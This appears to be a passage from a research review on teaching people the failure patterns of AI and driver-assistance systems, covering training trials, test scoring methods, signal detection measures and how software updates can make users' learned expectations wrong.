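The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points compared with AI alone (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), or about one more correct answer for every 20 photographs. They made no difference on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was much better than people at answering these, and that its explanations often expressed uncertainty. People could therefore tell when to be careful, even without a lesson.

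It is less certain that the rules themselves made the difference. Another group had simpler lessons, with practice and feedback but no rules, and averaged 80.4% on traffic lights. This was not significantly better than no lessons, but it was only 2.2 points below the full lessons, a gap too small to confirm with 50 people per group.

The recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy on either task. On the questions, people who had recommendations without lessons were about 5 points less accurate than people with AI alone, although this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.10 after correction). They also took 6 seconds longer per question. On traffic lights, adding recommendations to the lessons raised the share of photographs on which people used the AI's answer from 25.5% to 66.5% without raising accuracy. Their accuracy ended up near the AI's own 79.0%, so they may have followed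 the recommendations instead of looking closely at the photographs.

Everyone in the trial, including those without lessons, first read a card about the AI's training data and accuracy, so the results show what lessons add to a written description. The card said that the AI was right on only 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights. Participants could not use this condition to decide when to trust the AI, because anyone who knows that a photograph contains a traffic light has already answered the question. The rate at which the AI is wrong when it reports no traffic light would have been more useful.

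### Accurate, idealised and overcautious descriptions

Users will also compare a summary with their own experience of the system. Beggiato and Krems studied this with 51 drivers in a simulator. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Three matched groups of 17 read different descriptions of the same ACC system. One description was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of highway three times within six weeks.

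The drivers also had a visual task to do whenever they felt able to look away from the road. A driver who does less of it as a risky situation develops is probably expecting trouble, so the researchers used this decrease to measure awareness.

| Description | Trust and acceptance | Awareness of risky situations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Drivers did less of the visual task when a situation ACC might not handle arose |
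| Idealised, with problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers did less of the task only after they had met the problem once |
| Overcautious, with false problems added | Started lower, then rose steadily | Awareness of the false problems had declined by the second drive |

All three groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Experience corrected the misunderstandings left by both kinds of wrong description, but drivers given the idealised one met their first failure unprepared and lost trust in the system. The correctly informed drivers saw the same failures without losing trust. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) reports a similar result for more highly automated cars, where trust fell temporarily after a malfunction, but not among people using a more transparent version of the system.

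Problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. This made the overcautious group's models more accurate, because those problems did not exist. But until a problem occurs, a driver can't tell whether the warning about it is true. In the on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues, the system's real limits also faded from drivers' mental models when they did not encounter them.

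The thesis concludes that more information is better in the long run, because even the overcautious description lowered trust only at first. The experiment supports telling people about real problems, but it supports giving them a long list less strongly. If drivers forget warnings that are never confirmed, they may also learn from each unnecessary entry that the summary is unreliable. The drivers made only three trips, so the experiment can't show how well even a correct description works after a year.

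### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

Some researchers doubt that drivers should learn many limits. *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) compared training about the limits of driver assistance with training about the driver's responsibility to stay engaged. Both led to similar knowledge and similar intentions to rely on the system. Both also lowered trust in the system for situations where it may not work, but the training about limits was also associated with a negative bias towards the system.

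A later simulator trial, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), added a group with no training. DeGuzman and colleagues report that when there was no sign of trouble on the road, drivers who had learned about their responsibility took fewer glances of three seconds or more at another task than either other group. Drivers who had learned about limits took over more slowly than those with no training, possibly because they were trying to remember whether the situation was on the list.

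This seems to conflict with the motorcycle experiment by Gaspar and colleagues, in which drivers who had learned ACC's limits reacted faster, although they probably also knew more to begin with. The training also differed, and a few well-explained limits may help where a long list does not. Even in the 2024 trial, the training about responsibility had additional benefits in the situations it covered, such as more time spent looking at cues of an upcoming event.

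A reasonable summary for drivers therefore starts with their job, which is to watch the road and act without waiting for the system, and then lists a few specific edge cases. The general advice covers unlisted failures, and the list helps drivers recognize when to act early.

Knowledge also doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments with 60 drivers each. In the first, all drivers learned what driver assistance does, how to switch it on and off, and where it fails. One group also answered questions and got feedback, and another learned about distraction and overtrust. The second compared video training with training in a real car, and demonstrations with practice.

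All the training increased knowledge. Feedback produced the largest gains in the first experiment, and training in a car produced larger gains than video in the second. However, in a simulator, no type of training led to significantly better decisions than the others about when to switch the system off. Neither experiment compared training with no training, so they don't show that training has no effect on decisions, only that the training that raises test scores most won't necessarily lead to the best driving.

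### Ways of delivering a summary

A team can teach the same entry before use, as a worked case, through simulator practice, or as a reminder when the user has to decide. The table's judgements about retention are tentative because few of these trials retested people after a long gap.

| Delivery | Cost | Retention | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or video beforehand | Low | Limits that users never meet tend to fade | People don't read it, or read it and act as before |
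| Worked cases with feedback | Moderate, mostly in choosing cases and in learners' time | Probably better than text, because learners have to answer | Learners overestimate how often the system fails or apply a rule too widely |
| Simulator practice | High | Probably good for the few situations it includes | More workload, less trust, and simulated failures that differ from real ones |
| Reminder at the decision | Low for each user, but it takes time at every decision | Users don't need to remember | People ignore it or follow it without thinking, and it may not appear when needed |

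Earlier trials cited in Zhang and colleagues' review give some evidence that practice works better than text. In a 2019 study by Boelhouwer and colleagues, information based on owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. In a 2012 study of forward collision warning by Koustanaï and colleagues, drivers who practised in a simulator understood the system better, trusted it more, drove more safely and reported a lower workload than drivers who had only read about it. Practice can therefore raise trust, although the drivers in Pradhan's study who met rare edge cases trusted ACC less.

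In a trial summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2020), ninety drivers used a printed guide, a video or an in-person session to learn about a system that steers and controls speed. They then drove about 31 miles on a highway (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020). According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, the in-person session led to better use of the system than the guide or the video.

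Whether practice has a lasting advantage is uncertain. In *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, Miller (2022) proposed training one group of drivers on routine situations and another on both routine and extreme ones, then testing them about a month later on familiar and new situations. This would show whether drivers remember the training and can apply it to new situations, but the paper contains only the plan and its hypotheses.

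Reminders solve the problem of forgetting only if the system can recognise when they are needed. ACC can't warn about a motorcycle that it hasn't detected, but it can usually detect that the vehicle ahead has left the lane, and could then remind the driver to check what is in front. An X-ray program could display "look behind the heart" with every clear report. In the earlier screening example, only about one in 930 of these reminders would accompany a missed cancer, so radiologists would probably soon stop noticing them. It would be better to show the reminder only when the image has a feature that makes a miss more likely. Poor contrast behind the heart might be one such feature, but this would need to be tested.

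### Getting people to take the training

Training also has to reach the people who use the system. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) studied which training materials drivers use without being told to. Participants drove a new electric car for 107 miles with a simple flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages at chosen points on the route.

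More than 80% of drivers who received the interactive messages completed most or all of them, and drivers were more likely to report using these than the video or the flip-book. In separate focus groups, owners of cars with partial automation said they learned mainly by trial and error, and they rejected the idea of an in-person demonstration. Many owners may therefore decline the method that was most effective in the ninety-driver trial.

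Greatbatch and colleagues did not test whether the interactive messages taught people anything. They also chose a quiet route and played the messages only in safe places, which would be harder to do for every driver on every road. Still, training only the buyer would miss many drivers. Greatbatch and colleagues cite a finding that the driver was not the registered owner in about two out of five vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

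*Certified to Drive* (Mukherjee, Parekh and Tayal, 2025) proposes two ways for American states to teach drivers about partly automated cars. The first is to produce short official videos and documents and add the material to existing driving courses and tests. The second is a mandatory course with theory and hands-on practice, leading to a certificate that drivers would renew every few years or after a major update to the car. Insurers could offer certified drivers a discount, as 37 states already require for approved defensive driving courses.

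Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that certification would be expensive, hard to enforce and difficult to provide in rural areas, and that some drivers would see it as infringing on their freedom. Courses would also need frequent updates. The argument for making training compulsory is that many drivers won't seek it out, and the research on manuals and dealerships supports this. But the proposal is a policy argument, and its comparison with pilots and truck drivers doesn't show how much a short course would reduce crashes among ordinary motorists.

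The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that if the certificate depends mainly on a written test, drivers could pass it without making better decisions on the road. A general course also can't teach every car's error boundary, because one car's ACC may detect stopped vehicles that another misses. The course could teach responsibility and a few common failure patterns, while the manufacturer supplies a summary for each model.

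### Combining experience and description

The best argument for learning from experience is that people remember and act on what has happened to them. In the three-description experiment, even drivers who had read nothing about ACC's problems were more careful in the situations that called for it after encountering them once. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues likewise found that experiencing a failure made drivers' mental models more accurate. Drivers also learn how the system behaves on their own roads and can discover failures that no tester has listed.

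The best argument for describing failures to users in advance is that their first encounter with one may kill someone. Correctly informed drivers were already careful before their first failure, while the others learned about the problem only by encountering it. Descriptions can also cover rare and hidden failures, and users learn much faster from them than from use alone. The new ACC owners learned little about the system's limits in six months of driving with it.

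A trainer can describe some failures in advance and let users learn about others through experience. Users need descriptions of the serious failures before they first use the system. They can learn mainly through use about failures that are harmless and frequent, such as adaptive cruise control slowing on a curved ramp. Someone still has to explain the cause so that they don't draw the wrong lesson. Simulators or past X-rays can give users safe experience of the serious failures that they rarely meet or never hear about.

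Users would then need reminders about the failures they have not met. The thesis on ACC suggests showing these periodically on the car's display. To choose which ones to show a driver, the manufacturer would need a record of the failures that driver has experienced. A car can record that it lost track of the vehicle ahead on a bend, so it could stop reminding a driver who has often experienced this. But it cannot record a motorcycle it never detected, so that reminder should keep appearing even if no failure has been recorded. A hospital tailoring reminders to each radiologist has the same difficulty with missed cancers.

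## Testing what users have learned and revising it after updates

After a lesson on motorcycles, a driver may be able to repeat the rule but fail to recognise the next rider it applies to, or may recognise the rider but still brake too late. A trainer needs a different test for each problem.

### Four tests and what each can miss

| Test | What the user does | What a good score can hide | What a poor score can hide |
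|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Answers whether ACC will detect a motorcycle near the edge of the lane | A user who can't spot the situation on the road, or doesn't act on it | A user who brakes early out of habit |
| Predicting failures on new cases | Marks which of 100 new X-ray reports are probably wrong | General suspicion of the system | Errors that no visible feature gives away |
| Behaviour when a failure occurs | Drives in a simulator until ACC misses a motorcycle | Luck, or a habit of braking for everything | Inattention in a user who knows the limit |
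| Team accuracy | Reads 100 X-rays with the program's help | A strong program and a user who accepts everything | A user who knows the program is wrong but has no better answer |

In *Identifying Outcome Measures to Evaluate Drivers’ Knowledge of Vehicle Automation*, Hungund, McDonough and colleagues (2024) collected more than 120 measures from driving research and sorted them into nine categories, from eye movements to crashes. They suggest that direct tests of knowledge might be the gold standard, but researchers have no standard questionnaire, and a single test after training may not separate what drivers learned from what they already knew. Experts consulted for the study also warned that knowledge can be harmful, for example if drivers know how to fool a system that monitors their attention.

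Knowledge questions also cover only what their writers thought to ask. None of the 54 statements that Pradhan and colleagues used to test mental models of adaptive cruise control mentions a motorcycle, so a driver could score well without knowing how the system can fail around motorcycles.

Staged failures show what users do, but a short drive has room for only a few, and drivers become watchful after the first. Testers should also include situations that the system can handle. In the simulator study by Pradhan and colleagues, drivers switched ACC off at 3.2% of ordinary sights, such as billboards, and at 25.8% of routine edge cases. Without the lower figure, testers could not tell whether these drivers recognised the edge cases or just switched ACC off often.

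Hungund and colleagues had 65 people drive with ACC in simulators and used machine learning to find which measures best predicted a driver's knowledge. Where drivers looked was important in all the relevant models, while speed and steering were useful mainly when drivers had to take over. The researchers recommend combining several measures. They also call confidence a strong predictor of knowledge, but a trainer who relied on it would misjudge drivers like the confident but poorly informed ACC owners described earlier.

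Team accuracy is the measure closest to what a hospital cares about, but it means little without a comparison. In the earlier invented example, a user who accepted every output was right 93.2% of the time, so a score of 93% would not be evidence of learning. The tester needs to compare the team's score with those of the system alone, the user alone, and similar users who have the system but no training. According to research that Mozannar and colleagues review, people working with an AI do no better than the more accurate of the two alone, so beating both is a demanding standard.

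### Scoring confident errors

A driver who is sure that ACC can steer the car is probably in more danger than one who thinks so but has doubts, yet both would get the same mark on an ordinary true-or-false test. Pradhan and colleagues therefore asked drivers how strongly they agreed with each statement and how confident they were. They converted agreement to a score from −5 to 5, with positive numbers for right answers. They then multiplied the score by 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high confidence if the answer was right, and by 1, 2 or 6 if it was wrong. The table shows the scores for the strongest possible answers.

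| Confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 × 1 = 5 | −5 × 1 = −5 |
| Medium | 5 × 2 = 10 | −5 × 2 = −10 |
| High | 5 × 3 = 15 | −5 × 6 = −30 |

A driver scores −30 for strongly agreeing, with high confidence, that adaptive cruise control can steer the car. That cancels two equally confident right answers. The driver's final score is the average over all 54 statements.

The rule discourages drivers from claiming high confidence without good reason. If a driver gives the strongest answer and has a probability q of being right, the expected score is 20q − 10 with medium confidence and 45q − 30 with high confidence. High confidence therefore gives the higher expected score only when q is above 80%.

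The average can still hide the errors that the rule penalises most. A driver who gives 42 right answers and 12 wrong ones, all as strongly and confidently as possible, averages (42 × 15 − 12 × 30) ÷ 54 = 5. A driver who gives the strongest right answer to all 54 statements, but always with low confidence, also averages 5. The same average can therefore describe a driver with twelve dangerous beliefs or one who only needs reassurance. A trainer should list each driver's confident errors alongside the average and correct those errors first.

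### Separating recognition from suspicion

A prediction test is closer to real use because users have to notice the warning signs in cases they have not seen before. In a hypothetical test, users look at 100 new cases with an AI system's outputs, 20 of which are wrong, and flag the outputs they expect to be wrong. They take an equivalent test after a lesson on the system's failure patterns.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
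|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, out of 20 | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) |
| Correct outputs flagged, out of 80 | 8 (10%) | 24 (30%) |
| Share of flags that were justified | 43% | 37% |
| Right predictions, out of 100 | 78 | 70 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Response threshold (c) | 0.90 | 0 |

Users now catch more than twice as many errors, but they also flag three times as many correct outputs, and their predictions are right less often overall. A trainer who counted only the errors caught would see only the improvement. Even a user who flagged nothing would be right 80 times out of 100.

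Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates two possible causes of such a change. It assumes that each case raises some doubt in the user, that errors raise more doubt on average than correct outputs, and that the user flags a case when the doubt passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average doubt for errors and for correct outputs, in standard deviations. The *response threshold*, c, is how much doubt the user needs before flagging a case, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. It is higher when the user is more reluctant to flag.

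If H is the share of errors flagged, F is the share of correct outputs flagged, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Before the lesson, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.76. After it, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is 1.05. Users have become somewhat better at telling errors from correct outputs, but their threshold has dropped from 0.90 to 0.

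If the lesson had only made users more willing to flag outputs, d′ would have stayed at 0.76. At that level, users who flagged 30% of correct outputs would have flagged about 59% of errors, or 12 out of 20. So about six of the eight extra errors they caught came from flagging more, and only about two from better recognition. A general warning that the system makes mistakes might have achieved most of the gain. A trainer could check by giving a comparison group only such a warning.

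After the lesson, users are more suspicious. They miss eight fewer errors but flag 16 more correct outputs, which is worthwhile if missing an error is more than twice as bad as making an unnecessary check.

The trainer should also look at which correct outputs users flagged. If most of them resemble the failure pattern, users have applied the rule too widely, and contrasting cases may help. If they are spread over all kinds of cases, users have become more wary in general. Results for one person are too uncertain to support either conclusion. With only 20 errors in each test, the standard error of one user's change in d′ is about 0.48, larger than the improvement of 0.29.

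### Teaching the failures of language models

The lessons tested by Mozannar and colleagues improved team accuracy when people looked for traffic lights, but not when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated three possible reasons why the lessons didn't improve accuracy with GPT-3.5. The language model might have had no failure patterns worth teaching, the automated method might have described the model's failures badly, or team accuracy might have been the wrong measure.

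The researchers calculated two figures to judge whether a group of questions was worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and the *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 200 errors in total, and gets 24 questions about fractions wrong and 36 right, coverage is 12% and the error ratio is 0.67. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model gets at least a third of the group's questions wrong.

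They applied this to existing answers from models released by 2024, grouping the questions by labels people had already given them. One set of questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and the other from MathCAMPS, a collection of 4,900 school maths problems.

| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of the model's errors they cover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU maths | All 5 subjects | 100% |
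| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 subjects | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 5 skills | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 skill | 11.2% |

Teachable failure patterns existed, but their value varied. Every MMLU maths subject qualified for GPT-3.5, so a user only needs to learn to distrust it on that kind of maths. GPT-4o had only one qualifying pattern, and a user who learned it perfectly would still have no warning of almost 89% of the model's errors. The researchers also excluded one skill with 0% accuracy because its extreme ratio would have distorted the results, although users would find such a pattern easy to learn and very useful.

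Stringham and colleagues then tested whether four automated methods could find the known patterns. The simplest was to give GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and ask what they had in common. Another compared wrong answers with right ones. The other two grouped similar questions and then described each group, and Mozannar and colleagues had used one of these two to write their lessons. Another language model rated how well each description matched a known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). In a check of the simplest method, its ratings agreed closely with a person's.

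The simplest method averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and questions. The method behind the earlier lessons averaged at most 3.25. The researchers judged that a description rated 4 usually has enough detail to teach, while one rated 3 often omits something important. For example, a description of abstract algebra as "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning" received a 3. A user reading this would probably distrust the model on far too many questions.

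Real teams would probably do worse, because the researchers gave at least two of the methods the number of patterns to find, which a team with a new system would not know. The rating measured how many real patterns a method recovered and did not penalise it for adding false ones, so the results don't show how many false patterns users would have to learn.

To answer the last question, 20 people read 20 exam questions and chose for each one to use the AI, not use it, or say they were uncertain. They then learned the descriptions from the earlier trial and answered the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009). People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11.

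Some lessons made participants less accurate. On questions about moral scenarios, they chose the right answer 64% of the time before teaching and 12% afterwards. They had learned that the model does well on sociology, and Stringham and colleagues think they applied this lesson to moral questions, where they should not have relied on the model. A summary that lists a system's strengths can therefore create new overreliance if users assume those strengths extend to other topics.

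### Whether prediction is enough

Stringham and colleagues did not measure team accuracy, so no single experiment shows teaching improving prediction while leaving team accuracy unchanged. That pattern comes from comparing their study with the earlier trial, which used online workers. Their 20 participants were mostly doctoral students and their friends. The researchers had tried online workers too, but trusted only two of six to have understood the task, so the 20 participants may have learned more than the workers in the earlier trial.

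Better prediction might still not improve team accuracy, because people working alone in the earlier trial answered only 52.8% of the questions correctly. Suppose a lesson covers a fifth of the questions, and GPT-3.5 gets 45% of those right. If people recognised all the questions the lesson covers and answered them themselves with their usual accuracy, they would gain about 8 points on those questions and 1.6 points overall. If the model got 60% of them right, overriding it would make people less accurate. Users may also sensibly accept doubtful advice when they have nothing better, so team accuracy would be a poor test of what they had learned.

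Predicting failures is a fair measure of learning in principle, but this study's scoring was too lenient. The researchers scored answers by whether they followed the guidelines, not by whether users correctly predicted if the model would be right. If a guideline was to avoid a topic, users earned a point for avoiding it even on questions that the model answered correctly.

The scoring also made some improvement almost inevitable. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the guidelines. The expected answer to each was "uncertain", which participants could not have known before seeing the guidelines, and the score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. If these questions made up a quarter of the test and counted like the others, they alone would add about 16 points to the average, roughly the size of the whole improvement. The study also describes no comparison group, and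 participants saw the same questions twice.

A stronger study would use new questions, compare people's predictions with what the model gets right and wrong, and report hits and false alarms separately. It would include one group that received no teaching and another that received only a general warning. Participants could earn money for accurate predictions. Anthis and colleagues, for example, paid participants 10 cents for each correct guess about whether an AI tool would succeed.

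Even an excellent score on a prediction test would not show that users are ready, because people in the earlier exemplar experiment often failed to follow the right rules after writing them down. A hospital should therefore use the test to check whether its doctors have learned the failure patterns, then measure how accurate the doctors and the AI are together when doctors have their usual options, such as asking a colleague or ordering another scan. If doctors predict errors well but the team's accuracy doesn't improve, they need a better alternative to the AI's answer rather than more training on its errors.

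### When a better system makes its users worse

What a user has learned about an error boundary can become wrong when the developer updates the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and accepts advice that she should now question. The paper also describes Tesla's over-the-air updates to Autopilot as a similar challenge.

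They measure this risk with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In an invented example, the old version of an AI system is right on 80 of 100 cases, and updates A and B are each right on 85. Update A corrects 5 of the old errors and makes no new ones, while update B corrects 15 and makes 10 new ones. The user knows exactly which cases the old version gets wrong, overrides it on those, and is right 90% of the time.

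| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the system gets right | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Compatibility score | | 80 ÷ 80 = 1 | 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875 |
| Team accuracy if the user keeps the old mental model | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Team accuracy once the user has learned the new error boundary | 98% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With update B, the system's accuracy rises by five points, but the team's falls by ten because the user accepts all ten new errors. The user also keeps overriding the system on the 15 cases it now gets right. Relearning would make up the loss, but it can raise team accuracy at most half a point above the original level.

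Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in their assembly-line game. Halfway through 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Players earned more after the update if it made no new errors, but if it did, they earned less than players who kept the old, less accurate version. Performance fell at the update and later levelled off as players relearned. But they saw the result of every decision, and the AI still failed in about one round in seven. A radiologist who rarely hears about missed cancers could keep an outdated mental model of an AI for years.

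Training a model on more data does not guarantee a compatible update. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance improved every time, but the compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new model got 60% of the cases that the old model had got right wrong. The old models were trained on very little data, so a routine update to an established product may change less.

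A developer can reduce new errors by changing how the system learns. Training normally minimises a *loss*, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty that applies only to cases the old version got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ increases the penalty for new errors. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a larger loss.

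New errors do the most harm where users have learned to rely on the system. If a doctor already rechecks every X-ray taken with a portable machine, new errors on those images will mislead her less. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore extends the method to account for individual users. When all the radiologists in a department share one program, the department may have no practical way to give each one a different version, so it still needs to tell them what has changed.

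### When to retest a summary

A summary of edge cases can become incorrect after an update even if the compatibility score is high. Suppose a car's new software correctly handles 9,990 of the 10,000 situations that the old version handled correctly. The score is 0.999, but if all ten new failures involve motorcycles in the middle of the lane, drivers need to know that before they use the new version. The team should run both versions on the same cases and check the new errors for patterns.

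Other changes can also make a summary wrong, even when the software stays the same. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Change | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New software version | An X-ray program learns from additional images | Every listed pattern, with a search for new ones |
| New equipment | A car model gets a different radar, or a hospital buys another scanner | The same, using data from the new equipment |
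| New reporting threshold | The program needs stronger evidence before it reports a nodule | Misses and false alarms in every group |
| New conditions of use | A hospital starts using the program for children | Failure rates in the new group |
| New display or controls | The car shows differently that ACC has switched off | Whether users notice and respond in time |

The last change may not affect the error boundary, so the team has to test people instead of the system. Drivers who switch cars face several of these changes at once, and Hungund and colleagues report that researchers know little about how training on one vehicle transfers to another.

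A team should be slower to remove a warning than to add one. In the earlier example entry, ACC missed 6 of 20 motorcycles near the edge of the lane. If the updated system misses only 1 of 20 in new trials, the failure may remain. The 95% confidence interval for the new miss rate runs from about 1% to 24%, and two equally good versions would show a difference at least as large as 6 misses versus 1 about 9% of the time. The team should keep the warning, add the new figures and test the system on more motorcycles. If a new version misses several motorcycles in the middle of the lane, where the old one missed almost none, the team should warn drivers while it investigates.

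Experienced users need the most help after an update because they have the most to unlearn. If a notice mentions only "improved performance," they may rely on the system more without knowing where it has improved. A more useful notice would tell a radiologist that the program now finds most nodules behind the heart but misses more near the collarbone. The hospital can then give her a short test in which she predicts where the program will fail, using some cases where the old and new versions differ and some where they agree. If she still flags the old errors and overlooks the new ones, she is using her old mental model of the program despite having read the notice.
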